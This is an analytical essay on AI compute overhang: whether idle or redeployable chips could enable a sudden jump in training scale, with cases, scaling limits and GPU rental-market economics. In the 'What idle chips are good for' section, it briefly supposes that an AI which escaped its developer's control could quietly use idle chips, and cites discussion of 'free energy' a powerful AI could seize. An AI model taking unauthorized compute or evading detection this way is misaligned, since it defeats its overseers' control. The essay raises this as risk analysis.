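Until 15 September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency ether by "mining", or using graphics cards to quickly run huge numbers of simple calculations. That day, the Ethereum network switched to a system in which participants deposit ether instead of doing these calculations. The income from mining ether stopped immediately.

Just before the switch, the network performed about 900 trillion of these calculations, called hashes, every second. An RTX 3080, one of Nvidia's better gaming cards at the time, could do about 100 million, so the network had the mining power of roughly nine million such cards. For the arithmetic used in AI training, an RTX 3080's peak speed is about a sixteenth of an H100's. By that measure, the miners' hardware was equivalent to up to 550,000 H100s, more than twice the number of GPUs at Colossus 1. The true figure was lower,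 since many cards were older and some of the mining power came from specialised machines that could do nothing else.

There seems to be no reliable count of the cards that went to AI. Some miners turned to smaller cryptocurrencies, which paid far too little to keep them all in business, and many sold their cards to gamers. A few companies switched to other computing work. HIVE, a Canadian mining firm, said in 2023 that it was turning to AI and other computing work with a fleet of about 38,000 Nvidia GPUs. Even if all of them had gone to AI, that would be less than half a percent of nine million. CoreWeave, now a large supplier of AI computing, also began as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business on data-centre GPUs that it bought new.

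Most cards stayed out of AI partly because they had too little memory and very slow links between them. Mining needs almost no communication between cards, so miners had often saved money by attaching several to one cheap computer through the narrowest workable connection. A hobbyist could run a small image generator on a used card, and some probably did, but a developer could not have combined a million of them for a training run. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software was another obstacle, because it prohibited use in data centres except for mining.

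The timing was also poor, because ChatGPT appeared eleven weeks after the switch and the rush for AI hardware followed in 2023. By then many of the cards were in people's homes. If the rush had come first, someone might have used the better cards for inference, though they would still have been poorly suited to large training runs.

The nine million cards were a nearly perfect example of idle compute, but they added very little redeployable compute for frontier training. Their jump factor for a large run was about 1, and they had no visible effect on the abilities of leading models. This is evidence against counting idle chips as an overhang without checking what they can do. It is weaker evidence about a surplus of modern accelerators, because owners have already connected those for AI work.

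### Factories that made gaming chips

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, uses "overhang" to mean more than installed chips. When ChatGPT appeared, the semiconductor industry was already enormous, and its factories could switch from one chip design to another. They shifted capacity to GPUs, which designers adapted for AI. Huge amounts of digital text were already available as training data, and most office work had already moved to computers, where AI could access it.

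The factories were busy making other chips, so switching them over displaced other products. This was an overhang in the capacity to make hardware. Hardly any of the gaming GPUs already in people's computers moved to data centres, even though Newman says such chips could easily be repurposed for training language models. The Ethereum cards suggest that factories were easier to repurpose than finished cards.

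According to Newman, the world's AI computing capacity grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and May 2026. He also gives a doubling time of seven months, which would mean only about 170-fold growth over that period. Both figures can be right if growth was faster in the early years.

Capacity that doubles every seven months takes nearly two years to grow tenfold, whereas OpenAI increased its compute for reasoning training tenfold in four months. New and retooled factories have transformed AI, but developers get hardware for a method several times faster if it can use chips already in data centres. Growth in production raised capabilities very quickly and fairly continuously, as the new hardware arrived gradually.

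The share of memory chip output that could still be switched to AI is shrinking. Newman cites an analyst's forecast that AI will use most of the world's output of working memory chips in 2026 and 69% in 2027. At 69%, moving all the remaining output to AI would multiply its supply by at most 1.45. Redirecting chips to AI has already raised the prices of laptops and phones.

### Other technologies

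Overhangs do not seem to be common in the history of technology. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for them in other technologies and found no clear example. He wanted to know whether a technology leaps back to its old trend after a pause in its progress, if the things it depends on kept improving during the pause.

The absence of examples is some evidence that sudden catch-up is rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many technologies had a fair chance to show it. If twenty had that chance and none showed an overhang, the underlying rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With five, it could be as high as 45%. Such chances are unusual, because the main input has to keep accumulating while the technology is stuck and still be useful when progress resumes. Accelerators meet both conditions better than most equipment because they can earn money from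 other AI work in the meantime.

Newman's comparison with the World Wide Web is a possible exception. The Web became a household name very quickly in the 1990s because offices and homes already had computers, many of them connected by modem to services such as AOL. People were using those machines for other things, and moving them to the Web took little more than installing a program. But this was a jump in the number of users, which is little evidence of whether the technology itself would suddenly become more capable.

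The cases from computing are few and unrepresentative. People write about the successful redirection of chips because it produced famous models, while a company that moved 20,000 accelerators to a disappointing method would probably keep quiet. The cases also overlap, since the new factories supplied many of the chips that went to reasoning models. So we can't use them to estimate how often installed hardware will suit a new method, or the typical jump factor.

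These cases can still show what is possible. One method behind reasoning models grew at least tenfold in a few months while developers' chips had other work, which is strong evidence that a new method doesn't have to wait for idle chips. Ethereum shows that millions of chips can fall idle without much benefit to AI. Neither case resembles a breakthrough after a long pretraining stall, in which a company would try to combine most of its chips into one run. OpenAI's experience in 2026 comes closest, but its compute figures are missing.

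| Case | Stock | Its work at the time | Speed of the move | Jump factor | Capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning models, 2024–2025 | AI developers' accelerators | Pretraining, experiments and inference | Four months from o1 to o3 | 10 for that step, perhaps 170 from R1's level to 10²⁶ operations | 14 index points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning |
| OpenAI's pretraining, 2026 | OpenAI's accelerators | Not published | Months, if chips moved | Unknown | Loss fell 7.1 times as fast as before |
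| Ethereum, 2022 | Graphics cards equal to about nine million RTX 3080s | Mining, then nothing | Idle within a day, but few seem to have reached AI | About 1 for a frontier run | No visible effect |
| Chip factories after 2022 | Capacity to make chips | Gaming GPUs and other chips | Years | About 1,000 for the world's AI compute since early 2022 | Fast, fairly continuous progress |

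## Which compute decides how sudden and how large a jump would be?

A better method can lead to a larger training run, more experiments, or more copies of a finished model running at once. Any of these could count as a jump, but they need different chips.

A larger training run is the most demanding use of compute. It needs chips joined by fast links, and one company has to control all the chips for weeks or months. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. OpenAI had slightly more at the end of 2025, but it was spread over several data centres.

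Chips for experiments are easier to find, because each experiment is a separate run. Epoch AI notes that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. Those runs don't have to exchange data, so they can use scattered clusters. A lab's own research chips are the natural source, since they already have the right software and no customer is waiting for them. But extra chips don't speed up research in proportion to their number. If a method needs ten rounds of week-long tests, each planned from the results of the last, ten times as many chips will let researchers try more variants in each round, but the ten rounds will still take ten weeks.

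Almost any suitable accelerator can run copies of a model, including those that just trained it. Meta had a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs for training its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. If one H100 generates 2,000 tokens a second in total and each copy needs 40, one chip can run 50 copies and the cluster can run about 1.2 million.

The number is so high because training gets through text very quickly. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, explain, because the chips also have to work backwards through the model to find the corrections. So a cluster that trained on D tokens in T seconds can afterwards generate about 3D/T tokens a second. If each copy needs v tokens a second,

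number of copies = 3D / (T × v)

For a given number of training tokens and length of run, the number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model slows training and running by the same factor. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days can run about 145,000 copies at 40 tokens a second each. Llama's cluster could run more copies because it was large for a model of that size and could have finished the training run in under two weeks.

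The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it, and it ignores memory. Suppose the lab runs the 70-billion-parameter model on groups of eight H100s, each group with 640 gigabytes of memory. The parameters take up 70 gigabytes in an 8-bit format. If each copy needs another 10 gigabytes for its own conversation, a group has room for 57 copies, and the whole cluster has room for about 170,000 instead of 1.2 million.

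These chips are all in use until the training run ends. The lab can then redirect all of them without dropping any customers. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts this kind of overhang if building AIs takes more computing power than running them. The lab probably had another run planned for the cluster, so redirecting the chips would mainly delay that run.

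The lab's parent company may have more usable chips. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute for recommender systems, which select the posts and advertisements people see. Many of those chips could run copies of a language model even if the links between them are too slow for frontier training.

Running more copies of a model gets more work done but doesn't make the model smarter. A jump in the number of copies therefore matters most if one copy can already do a skilled person's job.

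### What idle chips are good for

A lab can start using an idle chip the same day. It doesn't have to outbid anyone or break a contract, and its customers see no change in their service, so rivals and regulators have little to notice. Idle compute therefore matters more for a quick or secret jump than its size suggests.

Whether chips are idle would matter even more to someone with no right to use them. An employee running an unauthorised job, or an AI that had escaped its developer's control, might use idle chips for a while before anyone noticed, but taking busy ones would make somebody's work fail. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, discusses the "free energy" that a powerful AI could use to gain influence, including chips that nobody has yet hacked, secured or bid up in price.

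But a lab can also stop its own experiments without telling anyone. In the invented lab with a million chips, that would free five times as many chips as are idle. And idle chips aren't perfectly hidden, because they draw much more electricity once they start working.

### Why a valuable method gets busy chips

There is far more redeployable compute than idle compute, but the difference matters only if owners are willing to interrupt their current work. Their willingness depends on how much better the new method is. Suppose a chip earns $3,850 a month, about what Anthropic pays for one of SpaceX's GPUs. Few owners would bother to move it to a new method that raised its value to $4,000 a month, but owners would give up almost any other use for a method that raised it to $50,000.

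The method's value therefore sets the cost limit c on the curve Q(c, T), so anyone who counts only idle chips assumes the method is worth hardly anything. That is reasonable for most discoveries, but a discovery worth so little wouldn't cause a large jump, however many chips were idle.

This argument assumes that whoever finds the method either controls the chips or can pay for them. A start-up with the method but no money might be limited to chips nobody else wants, at least until it persuades an investor or a larger company to back it.

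### Nobody knows the method's value on the first day

A more serious problem is that the lab has to decide before it knows how much the method helps. At first it may have only a promising result from a small test, and many such results don't hold up at larger scale.

Suppose the lab thinks the method has a 5% chance of working at full scale, and that success would be worth $50,000 per chip. The expected value is $2,500 per chip, less than the $3,850 a chip earns from a customer in a month. So the lab leaves its 300,000 inference chips where they are and tries the method on 10,000 chips for a week. At $5.30 an hour per chip, the test costs about $9 million, less than 1% of the cost of moving all 300,000 for a month. If the test goes well and the lab raises its estimate of the chance of success to 60%, the expected value rises to $30,000 per chip and the move is clearly worth it.

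A sensible lab would therefore reallocate its chips in steps as evidence arrives. Reasoning models developed roughly this way, for example from o1 to o3.

These steps make the change more gradual for the lab, but not necessarily for outsiders. If the method again gets three times as much out of each chip, the model from the 10,000-chip test would still be weaker than those already on sale. The first model to beat them would come from a run on 100,000 chips, the size of the lab's last frontier run. That would be equivalent to using three times the compute of the last frontier run, and a run on all million chips would be equivalent to using 30 times as much.

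If the lab released both models, outsiders would see a threefold step and then a tenfold one. If it was worried about a rival and went straight from the test to the largest run, or kept the intermediate model to itself, they would see the whole factor of 30 at once. Step-by-step testing is good evidence against an overnight jump, but much weaker evidence against one within six months.

### How many years of growth is a jump worth?

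Frontier training runs grow quickly anyway, so it helps to ask how long ordinary growth would have taken to reach the same size. If the jump factor is F and frontier training compute grows by a factor of g each year,

years of growth = log F / log g

A tenfold increase in compute equals about 1.7 years of growth at fourfold a year. In its update of 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that growth has been fivefold a year since 2020, and elsewhere it gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The figure is less certain for the last two years because developers have published little about their largest models since early 2025.

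| Jump factor | Where it comes from | Years at fourfold growth | Years at fivefold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | The invented lab's idle chips | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Its experiments as well | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | Half of its inference chips as well | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | All its chips | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 170 | The ceiling after a two-year stall, in the extreme case | 3.7 | 3.2 |

The hypothetical lab's idle chips are worth about three months of growth, and its whole fleet is worth about 17 months. If the lab needs a month to move the chips and three or four months for the run, it gets 17 months of growth in four or five months. If it used only the idle chips, it would finish the run no earlier and gain only three months of growth.

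The table may slightly understate the effect of extra chips, because some of the fivefold annual growth comes from training for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Without longer runs, growth would be about 3.6-fold a year, and a cluster ten times as fast would equal 1.8 years of growth instead of 1.4. Epoch AI also expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because a run of more than about nine months could be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods.

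These are years of growth in compute. Better algorithms and data also contribute to AI progress, and moving chips doesn't give a lab 17 months of improvement in either.

### Why more chips don't make a run as short as you like

A lab with ten times as many chips usually can't do the same training run in a tenth of the time, because the steps of a run, each of which uses one batch of text, have to happen one after another. Within a step, each layer of the model also needs the output of the layer before. If a run takes 500,000 steps and no step can take less than two seconds, the run will last at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the lab has.

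The lab could use larger batches, so that more chips work on each step and the run needs fewer steps. This works well up to what researchers call the critical batch size. Beyond it, the extra text in a batch mostly suggests corrections that the rest of the batch has already suggested. A common approximation is

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of steps. With a batch ten times as large, it needs 1.1 times the minimum, so a lab that uses ten times as many chips cuts the training time by less than half.

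Larger batches sped up training of the older language model BERT, but only up to a point. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that researchers increased the batch size from about 65,000 tokens to 4 million and cut training time from three days to 76 minutes. When they doubled the batch from 8.4 million tokens to 16.8 million, they found no further speedup. The paper's formula puts the critical batch size at 12 million tokens, between those two sizes.

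Splitting the model itself among more chips also helps up to a point, but the chips then have to exchange results more often. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a three-month run could get before this traffic seriously slowed it. With mostly 2024 technology, chips start to spend much more time waiting once a run exceeds about 10²⁸ operations. Special high-speed links could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰. At around 10³¹, the delay before messages arrive makes it impossible to finish the run in three months, however many chips the lab has. These limits come from a theoretical model, and the researchers think much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise them.

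The invented lab is below all of them. A million H100s working at 40% of their peak speed for three months would do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. So the lab can probably make its next run ten times as large if it keeps the usual length, but it would have much more trouble finishing a run of the present size in a tenth of the time. Redirected chips therefore mainly affect the size of a jump, and the length of a run limits how sudden it can be.

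A new method may also be harder to spread over many chips than present ones. For example, pretraining could stall because developers, who usually train on each text only about once, had run out of good human writing, and a new method could then end the stall by getting more out of the same text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained small models repeatedly on the same data and found that they learned best with unusually small batches, probably because the noisier updates kept them from memorising the text. In one comparison with a fairly long deadline, 16 GPUs using small batches produced a better model than 64 GPUs using large ones in the same time.

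Min extrapolated to a full-size model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The best run would go through the text about 214 times in 340 million steps. It would need only about 6,144 H100s but take 22.6 years. Splitting the model across eight times as many chips would make the run 3.75 times as fast, but it would still take six years, and adding more chips after that wouldn't help. Larger batches would shorten the run but make the model worse.

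Min calls these numbers illustrative, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. But they show how a lab could have a million redeployable chips and be unable to use most of them for a training run. It could still use the chips left out for experiments or, once it had a good model, to run copies of it.

### Would capabilities catch up after a stall?

The jump discussed so far is in compute. People disagree about whether capabilities would jump too, mostly in debates about what would happen if governments paused large training runs and then let them resume.

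*Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by Zach Stein-Perlman, describes two simple possibilities for what happens after a pause. Labs might quickly catch up with where they would have been without it, or they might resume progress at the old rate, so that a two-year pause leaves them two years behind for good. AI Impacts expects something in between. The outcome depends partly on how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had done a training run of the same size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, then compute was only part of what made GPT-4 good, and a lab can't get the rest by redeploying chips.

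The essay also argues that AI progress leads to further progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract researchers and investors, help with research, and collect useful data from their users. A pause interrupts this process, so full catch-up is less likely than it would be if only chips mattered.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that AI progress depends on. Companies would make fewer chips and spend less on designing better ones, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in sequence, so it might take labs almost as long after the pause as it would have without one.

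In the comments, a critic replies that chip makers also sell to gamers and to companies that run existing models, and that a pause would probably stop only the largest runs. The critic then estimates that the first run after a three-year pause could be about 32,000 times larger. Three new generations of graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, give a factor of 64, better algorithms give another 64, and doubling spending each year gives 8.

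That total overstates the hardware gains. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which comes to a factor of 3.3 over three years, not the critic's 64. With the critic's other numbers unchanged, the total falls to about 1,700, of which hardware and spending account for a factor of 26. Without a pause, fivefold annual growth would have made training runs 125 times as large over the same period. On the day the pause ended, the lab would jump ahead by about two years' worth of growth, but it would still be behind where it would have been without the pause.

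Catching up is easier after a pretraining stall in which the chips stay busy. Over two years, a run that stayed the same size would fall behind the usual trend by a factor of 25. But if the lab's fleet grew 17-fold in that time, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and the run had originally used 10% of the chips, the lab could return to the trend with about 15% of its enlarged fleet, which it could easily spare. Its engineers would also have spent the two years working on reinforcement learning, experiments and customer service, and some of what they learned would help. They would mainly lack practice with very large runs.

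The 2023 post also argues that an overhang created by a pause would reduce safety researchers' time with powerful models only if labs used it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If the last stretch before superintelligence would have taken about two years anyway, labs would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and the post expresses doubt that they can. This now looks too confident for compute, because the compute used for reasoning training grew perhaps 170-fold in less than a year, which would take more than three years at the usual rate. But capability scores rose steadily over that period, without a jump, so the post may still be right about the resulting capability gains.

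That steadiness might not last. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzees to humans was biologically gradual but very quick by evolutionary standards, and other animals had no time to adapt. If AI crosses a similar threshold, a modest increase in compute could make a very large difference.

The page responds to people who wanted to build AI as fast as possible, so that the best models would always need much of the world's hardware and no overhang could build up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason for moving fast in 2023, and later set about building far more hardware. The page describes how an AI that occupies a large share of the world's chips might discover much better algorithms, after which those chips could run perhaps a thousand smarter AIs. The chips are busy throughout, so keeping hardware fully occupied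 does not protect against a jump if the new method needs much less of it.

The evidence for thresholds is weak, though. Human evolution is a single case, and nobody knows how much compute, if any, separates current models from a comparable change. That case is a reason not to extrapolate the steady rise in scores with much confidence, but it doesn't show whether a tenfold increase in compute would be enough to cross a threshold.

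### What if human-level AI needs only one graphics card?

Byrnes thinks the hardware requirement may be so low that it makes little difference which chips we count. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on making the algorithm efficient, a single gaming computer with an RTX 4090 (then Nvidia's best gaming card) could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

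He estimates that signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second. If each crossing does about as much useful work as one arithmetic operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second should be enough, which is within reach of such a card. He considers even this generous, because a program that used the brain's learning method directly wouldn't have to imitate every cell.

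*Foom & Doom 1* extends the estimate to training. Byrnes expects a future "brain-like" method to reach human level from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. He also thinks that getting from the point where the method looks irrelevant to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, and that a single training run might go all the way from one to the other.

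If he is right, the argument about overhangs comes too late, or as he puts it, "that horse has long ago left the barn". The hypothetical lab could run at least 50,000 human-level AIs on its idle chips alone. Even the graphics cards left over from Ethereum mining, which were nearly useless for frontier training, might have been a serious overhang. Redirecting busy chips would still allow many more copies, but the jump could happen without it.

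Byrnes's view depends on large language models never reaching superintelligence, because otherwise they might get there before the brain-like method matters. That assumption has become riskier. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of something that might stay unsolved simply because it is hard, and a proof made with AI followed in November 2026. The proof is not evidence about how much hardware a brain-like method would need, however.

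A more direct objection is that the efficient version of a method rarely comes first. Researchers would probably begin with a crude version that needs, say, a thousand times as much compute. One human-speed copy would then take a thousand graphics cards. If each accelerator counts as one card, the lab's idle chips could run 50 copies and its whole fleet 1,000. The crude version would also be worth running on a large cluster well before anyone could fit a better one onto a gaming computer, and the data centres built for language models could already run it.

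Byrnes replies that engineers would remove most of the waste early, while the method still looked unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of work could make much faster. He points out that far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones. That makes it plausible that a small group finds the method, but not that the group reduces its compute needs to one card before a company with a million accelerators hears about it. Until the method needs only one card, the number of chips the company could redirect would still matter a great deal.

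## How does the market's absorption of surplus compute change the size of a jump?

Owners of accelerators lose income when chips sit idle, so they will usually lower the rent until all the chips are in use. Economists call this market clearing. If a pretraining stall left a surplus of chips, most of them would probably soon be in use again, but a developer that discovered a better training method could try to get them back. Clearing therefore turns idle compute into redeployable compute, which costs more to use.

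### How a surplus disappears

In a hypothetical rental market, 10 million accelerators each rent for $3 an hour. Developers use 2 million of them for large training runs, and the other 8 million are used for other work. When pretraining stalls, the developers return their 2 million chips and the owners look for new customers.

How far the rent has to fall depends on the price elasticity of the other users' demand, written e. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in price leads them to rent about 1% more chips, and 0.5 means about half a percent more. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the number of chips they want is

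Q = A × p^(−e)

where p is the rent and A reflects the size of the market. For these users to take all 10 million chips instead of 8 million, the rent has to fall to $2.40 if e is 1, or to $1.92 if e is 0.5.

Some work that wasn't worth doing at $3 an hour becomes worthwhile at those prices. A law firm might have a model read its whole archive instead of a sample. An AI developer can also absorb its own surplus without a rental market, by cutting prices or raising its customers' usage limits. Second Thoughts reported the opposite during the shortage of spring 2026, when AI providers tightened limits or replaced flat fees with usage-based charges.

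Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented hardware, give older chips another use. Ornn, a company that publishes indexes of GPU rental prices, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that demand for running open models keeps older Nvidia GPUs useful after new generations appear.

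In principle, the rent could fall almost to the cost of electricity, since an owner who has already paid for a chip gains from any rent above its running costs. Colossus 1 needs about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, which costs about 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with e at 0.5, the other users in the invented market would have to absorb about 42 million chips before the rent fell that far, though no real elasticity would stay constant over such a range. Chips can still be idle for other reasons, such as a building that has no power yet or an international pause that forbids their use.

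Once the market has absorbed the surplus chips, a developer can no longer get them for the price of their electricity. A four-month run on 1 million chips takes 2.88 billion chip-hours. The electricity for that run would cost about $320 million on idle chips, while renting the chips at $2.40 each per hour would cost $6.9 billion.

### What it costs to buy chips back

Even $6.9 billion is too low, because renting a million chips away from other people raises the rent. If the developer takes a fraction f of the other users' chips, the rent has to rise until they want only the remaining 1 − f:

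(1 − f) × Q = A × p_new^(−e)

Dividing this by the original demand formula gives

p_new / p = (1 − f)^(−1/e)

| Share of the chips taken | Rent multiplied by, at e = 0.5 | At e = 1 | At e = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.56 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

In the invented market, taking 1 million of the 10 million chips for the run raises the rent from $2.40 to $2.67 if the elasticity e is 1, and the run costs $7.7 billion. If e is 0.5, the rent rises from $1.92 to $2.37 and the run costs $6.8 billion. The run costs less at the lower elasticity because the rent starts lower, even though it rises more steeply.

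If developers took back all 2 million chips, the rent would return to $3 in both cases, because the other users would again have 8 million. So market clearing alone doesn't make large training runs more expensive than they were before the stall.

This assumes that the other users' demand hasn't grown, but it probably will have. Suppose low rents encourage companies to build products that depend on AI, and after two years the other users would want 12 million chips at $3 an hour, up from 8 million. With e at 1 and still only 10 million chips, the rent would be $3.60, and taking back 2 million would raise it to $4.50.

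Higher rents shrink a poor developer's jump much more than a rich one's. A developer with $2 billion to spend could have powered all 2 million idle chips for four months and had more than half its money left. After the market cleared, with e at 1, it could rent only about 280,000 of them. A developer with $10 billion could still rent almost 1.3 million.

Rents also rise more steeply when several developers learn of the method at once. If two of them each want 10% of the chips, rents rise by 25% at e = 1 and by 56% at e = 0.5. Outsiders might notice such an increase before anyone had finished a training run. A developer that moved only chips it already controlled would be harder to detect. One that expanded in steps as its tests succeeded would spread the increase over months.

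It is hard to say which column of the table is closest to the truth. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, has figures on how American businesses respond to cheaper tokens. According to a Chinese news report, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July, but only 1.5% in August and September together and 1.65% in October, while token prices kept falling. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, concluded that usage no longer grew enough to make up for the lower prices. But if spending barely changed, usage must have grown about as fast as prices fell, which suggests an elasticity of about 1.

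In the month to 15 November, the average price fell 11.2% and usage rose 27.2%, implying an elasticity of about 2. These figures don't cleanly measure how demand for chips responds to price, because new models and products also change how much people use AI, and these businesses buy tokens, not chips. Over a few days the elasticity is surely lower, because a business can't redesign its product in a week, so a developer that needs compute quickly should expect to pay more than one that can wait.

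### Contracts and scattered users

The calculation so far assumes that every chip is open to the highest bidder. In practice, many renters sign contracts for years, and a newcomer can rent only chips that are not under long contracts. If contracts lock up 80% of the 10 million chips, a developer that needs 1 million has to take half of the remaining 2 million. With e at 1, the rent on those chips doubles to $4.80 and the run costs $13.8 billion. With e at 0.5, the rent quadruples to $7.68 and the run costs $22.1 billion.

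These figures assume that contract holders keep their chips whatever the price, but some would rather sublet. A company that pays $2.40 an hour for chips it barely needs could rent them out for twice that, $4.80. As more companies did so, the rent would fall back towards $2.67. The developer could then get the chips eventually, and the contracts would affect only how long it waits and who profits.

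Some AI startups already sublet servers. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published by The Information on 3 December 2026, described startups that had apparently rented too many. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, adds that these startups want to cover the cost of servers that sit idle between training runs, and that one of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business.

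华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese financial report on SemiAnalysis's data, explains that large AI labs and cloud companies locked up nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years. For most of 2026, rentals of less than three years hardly traded. A newcomer with an excellent method would have had trouble finding a large block of new chips to rent, but the large labs could redeploy the chips they had under contract without going to the market.

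Clearing can also scatter chips among many users. An owner might take a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that one developer used to rent and divide it among fifty customers with 2,000 each. The fast links are still there, but the owner can't offer the whole cluster again until the last customer leaves. If year-long leases end evenly over the year, only 25,000 GPUs become free in the first three months, whereas all 100,000 do if the owner can end every lease on 90 days' notice.

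Some of SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic will soon be this flexible. The first terms expire in January and March 2027, and either company can then cancel on 90 days' notice, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on Anthropic's prospectus. If SpaceX found a better training method a month after a term expired, it could have those chips back by summer, but it would lose the rent. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) puts Anthropic's total payments to SpaceX at $3.1 billion a month from December.

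### Fewer chips on order

Low rents also make new chips less attractive to buy. If a stock of 10 million accelerators was due to double but orders halve, only 5 million arrive and the stock reaches 15 million, a quarter less than planned. For a training run of a given size, the ceiling on the jump factor is also a quarter lower. A developer can outbid other users for existing chips within weeks, but it can't quickly get chips that nobody ordered, whatever it offers to pay.

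JPMorgan's June estimates put shipments of new AI chips at 10.1 million in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (Parekh 2026, in the newsletter *AI*). If 2027 shipments were half the estimate, the three-year total would be about 38 million instead of 50 million, or 23% less. The percentage loss of compute would be greater, because the newest chips are the fastest.

Investors already worry about such cuts. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information, warns that data centre companies may have to order fewer chips from Nvidia if rents keep falling. SemiAnalysis forecasts that worldwide spending on AI accelerators will fall 28% in 2028, to $758 billion, according to 快科技's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). Cheaper chips could account for part of the fall, and $758 billion would still buy a great many chips, so the installed stock could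 keep growing quickly even if the forecast is right.

The market's absorption of surplus compute only partly explains lower chip orders, since the original cause is the fall in demand for training. Owners would have even less reason to buy chips if their surplus stayed idle. A market that has absorbed its surplus has fewer chips for a new method to use than if training demand had never fallen, but probably more than if the surplus had sat unused.

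### How clearing could make a jump larger

Idle hardware can become hard to use even if the chips still work. Its owner may lay off the technicians, give up the electricity supply, or sell the servers one by one, as many Ethereum miners did with their graphics cards. A rented accelerator stays in its rack, with power, cooling, and staff who monitor it for failures.

Demand for cheap compute also gives owners a reason to keep chips longer. Second Thoughts reports that, until recently, people expected a GPU to be useful for three to five years. If a company installs the same number of chips every year, keeping each for six years instead of four gives it a 50% larger stock. If its installations grow by 50% each year, the stock is only 14% larger, because the older chips are a small part of it. The effect would therefore be greatest in a long stall, after deliveries had levelled off.

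Lower rents also let more people look for a new method. Testing an idea on 1,000 chips for 30 days costs $2.16 million at $3 per chip-hour and about $1.4 million at $1.92. A research group with $10 million could run seven such tests instead of four. More tests make a discovery more likely, but an earlier discovery leaves less time for hardware to build up. Cheaper experiments could therefore make a jump more likely but somewhat smaller.

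### Rents in 2026

Events in late 2026 provide a limited test of how quickly the market clears. Compute was scarce for most of the year. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading labs feared they had spent too little on compute, and cited OpenAI's closure of Sora as one of the choices this forced on them.

Older chips were still getting more expensive to rent in early autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of prices for completed H100 rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, despite a small fall in the final week. The median advertised price was $3.53 an hour. The two measures cover different rentals, so a change within one is more informative than the gap between them.

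The rental market weakened in November. SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35% and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering those H200s to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's index price of $6.53. SpaceX had a strong reason to lower its prices early because its leases are mostly short and it expects many new chips in 2027. By late November, Ornn's index for the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, was 24% below its mid-October peak.

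自由時報 notes that neither company has confirmed the report about the H200s. The companies also disagree publicly about their wider relationship. According to IT之家, Anthropic executives told analysts that the agreement with SpaceX would not continue past mid-2027, while Musk said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more.

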